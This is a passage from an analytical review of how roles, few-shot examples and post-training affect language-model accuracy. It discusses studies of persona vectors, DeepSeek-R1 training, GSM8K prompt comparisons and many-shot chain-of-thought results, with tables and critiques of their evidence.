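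The steering experiments by Bigelow and colleagues and the hidden-state comparisons by Kwon and colleagues both link a model's internal state to its apparent character. Neither study measured whether changes in that state made factual answers more or less accurate, so a role could change the hidden state substantially and still affect only tone.

The method of Halawi and colleagues could help show how novice roles produce wrong answers. Researchers could ask a model multiple-choice science questions while it plays a toddler, and read which option it ranks first after each layer. If the middle layers favoured the right option and later layers replaced it, the model would be imitating ignorance while still working out the answer. If the right option never ranked first after any layer, the role would be interfering with recall. The model would have to answer immediately, so that written reasoning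 could not affect the result.

For expert roles, researchers could follow Todd and colleagues by averaging the relevant heads' outputs over prompts that begin "You are a physics expert", then adding the resulting vector to prompts with no role. Higher accuracy would link the internal shift to better answers, without any words in the prompt that might clarify the task. They would also need to test a vector from an irrelevant role, such as a person with a favourite colour, and a random vector of the same size. If a vector from a novice role lowered accuracy, the steering might only have been too strong, a problem Bigelow and colleagues encountered.

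## Current assistants and reasoning models

Post-training gives current assistants a default role and way of answering, which users once had to supply through personas and few-shot examples.

### From example conversations to a built-in role

Developers could make a rough assistant out of a base model by prompting alone. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a 2021 prompt with 14 conversations in which an "Assistant" behaved helpfully. The user's request came next, and the base model continued in the same manner. Post-training builds this behaviour into the weights, so the examples are no longer needed.

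Marks and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of their evidence comes from networks' internal representations. The assistant axis already exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. System prompts, examples and training data can all shift the same persona vectors, which suggests that prompting and post-training act on some of the same internal variables.

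These findings are compatible with the idea that assistants answer as experts by default, but the findings concern traits such as malice and flattery, not accuracy on physics questions. Marks and colleagues point out that a character in a story may say that water boils at 50°C because the author wants the character to be wrong or doesn't know better. An expert role could correct only the deliberate mistake.

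The default Assistant role depends partly on the chat format. Without that format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued "Please write me a poem about cats" with file metadata, as if the request were a line in a programming notebook. But some of the Assistant's traits appear outside its own replies. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message about a coin toss. Heads meant a harmless probability question, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, whereas its base version usually gave the two outcomes of such tosses about equal probability.

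Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their model explains. They cite conflicting evidence on whether post-training only elicits existing abilities. Language models had difficulty learning unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain a new ability. They consider it too strong to say that fine-tuning merely conditions the base model's predictions. They also expect the case for pure elicitation to weaken as developers do more post-training, although they did not notice their model becoming less useful during 2025.

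### Emergent abilities and implicit examples

An earlier dispute raised a similar question about "emergent abilities", which small models lack and large models show, and which can't be predicted from the small models' scores. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that many of these abilities came from examples in the prompt. They tested 20 models on 22 tasks, with five examples and with none. Without examples, the largest GPT-3 base model showed a clear emergent ability on only two tasks, one about the grammar of nonsense words and one about Hindu mythology, neither of which requires much reasoning.

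Post-trained models can do many tasks without examples. Lu and colleagues proposed that this is because instruction tuning teaches a model to convert an instruction into something that works like a set of examples. They call this implicit in-context learning. To test it, they gave five examples to GPT-J, a base model, and none to Flan-T5-large, a much smaller instruction-tuned model. On 16 of 21 tasks, either both models clearly beat guessing or neither did.

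That overlap is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because it would also appear if some tasks were easier than others. The GPT-3 result is ambiguous too. Lu and colleagues attribute success with examples to something like training, whereas the elicitation account attributes it to a latent ability. They refined their prompts and checked outputs by hand to make sure base models understood the tasks, but a model may understand a request and still not continue with its best answer. Their proposal is also hard to refute, because if following an instruction counts as implicit in-context learning, no success by a post-trained model can be evidence against it.

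### Training a model to reason before it answers

For reasoning models, training also sets the form of the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the developer first trained a model, R1-Zero. Every training question came in the same template, which described an assistant that reasons and then answers, with each part inside its own tags. The training rewarded correct answers and proper use of the tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

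The template supplied a role, a format and an instruction to reason, all of which a few-shot prompt can also supply. To fine-tune R1, the more readable successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek collected thousands of long solutions, partly with few-shot prompts that included a long worked solution as the example. R1 therefore learned in training to write the kind of answer that such a prompt is meant to produce.

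In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes this training as elicitation. He says that if the right answer is among the base model's 15 most probable answers, training can make it the most probable one. R1-Zero's default answers still did not show everything it could do. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised its AIME score from 71.0% to 86.7%, so a better prompt would have had room to help.

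According to the blog post *Few-Shot Prompting*, DeepSeek's paper says that few-shot prompts consistently make R1 perform worse. That statement alone is not enough to tell how large the loss was or what the examples contained. If they contained short solutions, R1 might have reasoned less as a result, much as terse examples shortened LittleLearner's answers. Nature Asia also lists sensitivity to prompts among R1's limitations.

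### A detailed prompt on three OpenAI models

In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Imran Khan (2025) compared three prompts on GSM8K, one of the tasks that the largest GPT-3 model had failed without examples. The first was the question alone, and the second added "Let's think step-by-step". The third began "You are a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and told the model to show every calculation, use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and use no outside common sense. Khan ran each question once with each prompt.

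| Model | Questions | Question only | Step by step | Role and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

Khan calls this a "Prompting Inversion" because the detailed prompt did best on GPT-4o but worse than the step-by-step prompt on GPT-5. The difference on GPT-4o was only four questions. Even if the two prompts' results differed on only those four, chance would produce such a one-sided split one time in eight. The GPT-5 result is firmer. The detailed prompt got 31 fewer questions right than the step-by-step prompt, while chance would typically produce a net difference of no more than about 11. But the detailed prompt tied with the bare question, so it did not make GPT-5 worse than its default.

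The shrinking gain from step-by-step prompting is largely a ceiling effect. If e₀ is the error rate with the bare question and e₁ the rate with a longer prompt, the share of errors that the longer prompt removes is

(e₀ − e₁) / e₀.

The step-by-step prompt removed 36% of GPT-4o-mini's errors, 42% of GPT-4o's and, on the full test, 39% of GPT-5's. Its gain fell from 5 points to 2.4 with GPT-5 because that model had fewer errors to remove. The detailed prompt removed 50% of GPT-4o-mini's errors, 75% of GPT-4o's and none of GPT-5's, a drop that having fewer errors to remove cannot explain. The detailed prompt also told GPT-5 to work in steps, so the role it assigned or its other rules probably cancelled the benefit.

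Khan blames the detailed prompt's rules for making GPT-5 too literal. In one problem, Suzy's phone is one year old, Ben's is "two times older" and Brandon's is "four times older than Ben's". The expected answer for Brandon's phone is 8 years. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5 added two years to Suzy's one, making Ben's phone three years old instead of two. The prompt's ban on common sense plausibly caused this error, which would mean that the model followed a bad instruction rather than lacked the ability.

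Some of the study's details are unreliable. One case study gives the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and marks 17 as the wrong next number and 18 as the right one, although the gaps grow by one each time, which gives 17. The GPT-5 version name includes a date in October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model Khan tested. When the scoring program found no marked answer, it used the last number in the reply, which may have favoured the detailed prompt because that prompt required a marked answer.

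### Many worked solutions in one prompt

Khan's prompts contained no solved examples. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested solved examples on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. For recent models such as the Qwen2.5 series, adding examples did not improve results over an instruction to reason step by step. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models may not attend to the examples at all.

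Reasoning models may still benefit from a much longer prompt. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prompts with up to 128 worked solutions. Post-trained models without a reasoning mode improved steadily on classification as examples were added, but their scores on reasoning tasks were unstable and often fell. Reasoning models, including R1, mostly improved on mathematics. This doesn't necessarily contradict DeepSeek's statement, because the tabulated scores start at 16 examples. R1 might do worse with a few examples than with none and then recover, as some of the small GINC networks did.

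The next table shows how two reasoning models' accuracy changed with the number of examples. DetectiveQA asks questions about detective novels.

| Task | Model | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | 86.7% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | 89.6% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
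| DetectiveQA | Qwen3-14B | 76.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| DetectiveQA | GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 85.7% |

The reasoning models' gains are uneven. Qwen3-14B's gain in geometry came entirely between 64 and 128 examples, and its score on DetectiveQA fell. GPT-5.2 gained 5.2 points on DetectiveQA, but this amounts to eight more correct answers on a test that, judging from the percentages, had about 154 questions.

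GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% on geometry when Chung and colleagues ordered 16 examples so that the content changed gradually, and 72.7% when they ordered the same examples so that it changed abruptly. Its flat geometry scores are therefore not a ceiling effect, and example order still matters for a much newer model than GPT-3.

Chung and colleagues argue that reasoning models learn procedures from the solutions in the examples. To test this, they kept every example's question and final answer but replaced its working with the working from the first example. With 128 examples, this lowered geometry accuracy from 73.1% to 70.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 67.0% to 65.8% for Qwen3-8B, so the correct working helped a little. But much of the benefit of extra examples came from something other than their procedures. Going from 16 to 128 examples with the wrong working still raised accuracy by 3.6 points for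 Qwen3-14B and 8.1 points for Qwen3-8B, compared with 6.9 and 9.4 points with the correct working.

### Solutions written by the model itself

Chung and colleagues also replaced the datasets' solutions with ones the tested model had written. For Qwen3-14B, they used the first solution it produced for each problem, right or wrong. For the other two models in the table, they used only solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The figures are averages over five orderings of the examples.

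| Model and task | Examples | Dataset's solutions | Model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 16 | 86.3% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 128 | 91.2% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 16 | 23.6% | 35.6% (all wrong) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 90 | 32.8% | 36.1% (all wrong) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 16 | 58.4% | 61.1% (all wrong) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 90 | 57.4% | 59.5% (all wrong) |

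Neither the learning account nor the pure conditioning account easily explains why wrong solutions worked better than right ones, though the conditioning account could if the wrong solutions still looked like competent work. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model finds its own solutions easier to understand. The datasets' solutions may also disrupt the model's usual way of working, while its own do not. Without scores for prompts with no examples, it is impossible to tell whether the model's own solutions helped or only did less harm.

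Qwen3-8B did better with solutions from the 14-billion-parameter version than with its own when the prompt had 16 or 32 examples, but it did worse with them when the prompt had 64 or 128. Chung and colleagues did not test wrong solutions on the Qwen3 models because those models produced too few of them.

### Developers' advice on roles

*Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, the Wharton business school's summary of the persona trial by Basil and colleagues, reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all included persona prompts in their official guidance. Such advice can be sound even if expert roles rarely improve accuracy, because a role can also change what a model emphasises. In the summary's example, a model given the role of a compliance officer would emphasise different risks and opportunities from one given the role of a sales executive. A role used this way can still have drawbacks, such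 as the missed instructions that Ji and colleagues found.

Wharton also advises that clear instructions, relevant context and concrete examples improve answers more than a role does. The trial did not test those alternatives, so it cannot support that ranking. The results from Cheng and colleagues give little reason to prefer examples to a plain instruction for accuracy in mathematics. Examples are more clearly useful when someone wants an unusual format that a model is unlikely to produce by default.

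### Why an old prompt may stop helping

When a prompt no longer improves a model's score, the model may already use the relevant ability by default, the test may be too easy, or the prompt may interfere with how the model normally works. Cheng and colleagues' null result is consistent with the first explanation. GPT-5 had few errors left for the step-by-step prompt to correct, and Khan's detailed prompt probably interfered. Examples can still help with unfamiliar tasks, as solved map puzzles did for closed models from 2026.

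The explanations lead to different predictions. If a test is too easy, the gain should return on harder questions that require the same ability. If the model uses the ability by default, the gain should stay small on those questions too, but the model's base version should still benefit from the prompt. Interference should lower the score below what the model gets with the question alone, or cancel the effect of a useful instruction in the same prompt.

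Observations of commercial products can't show whether a prompt draws out latent ability or shifts the output distribution, because the products differ in too many ways. A newer model may have more knowledge, different post-training, a reasoning mode and a hidden system prompt that already assigns a role. It may also have seen the test questions in training. Outsiders usually can't test its base version or inspect its hidden states, and the developer may change the model without changing the product's name.

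Researchers could make a better comparison with open models by giving DeepSeek's base model, R1-Zero and R1 the same questions at several levels of difficulty, with either no examples, examples with short solutions, or examples with long solutions. If long solutions raised the base model's score close to R1's but did not improve R1's, training had probably made the examples redundant. If short solutions lowered R1's score and long ones did not, the drop in performance that DeepSeek reported probably came from the style of the examples.
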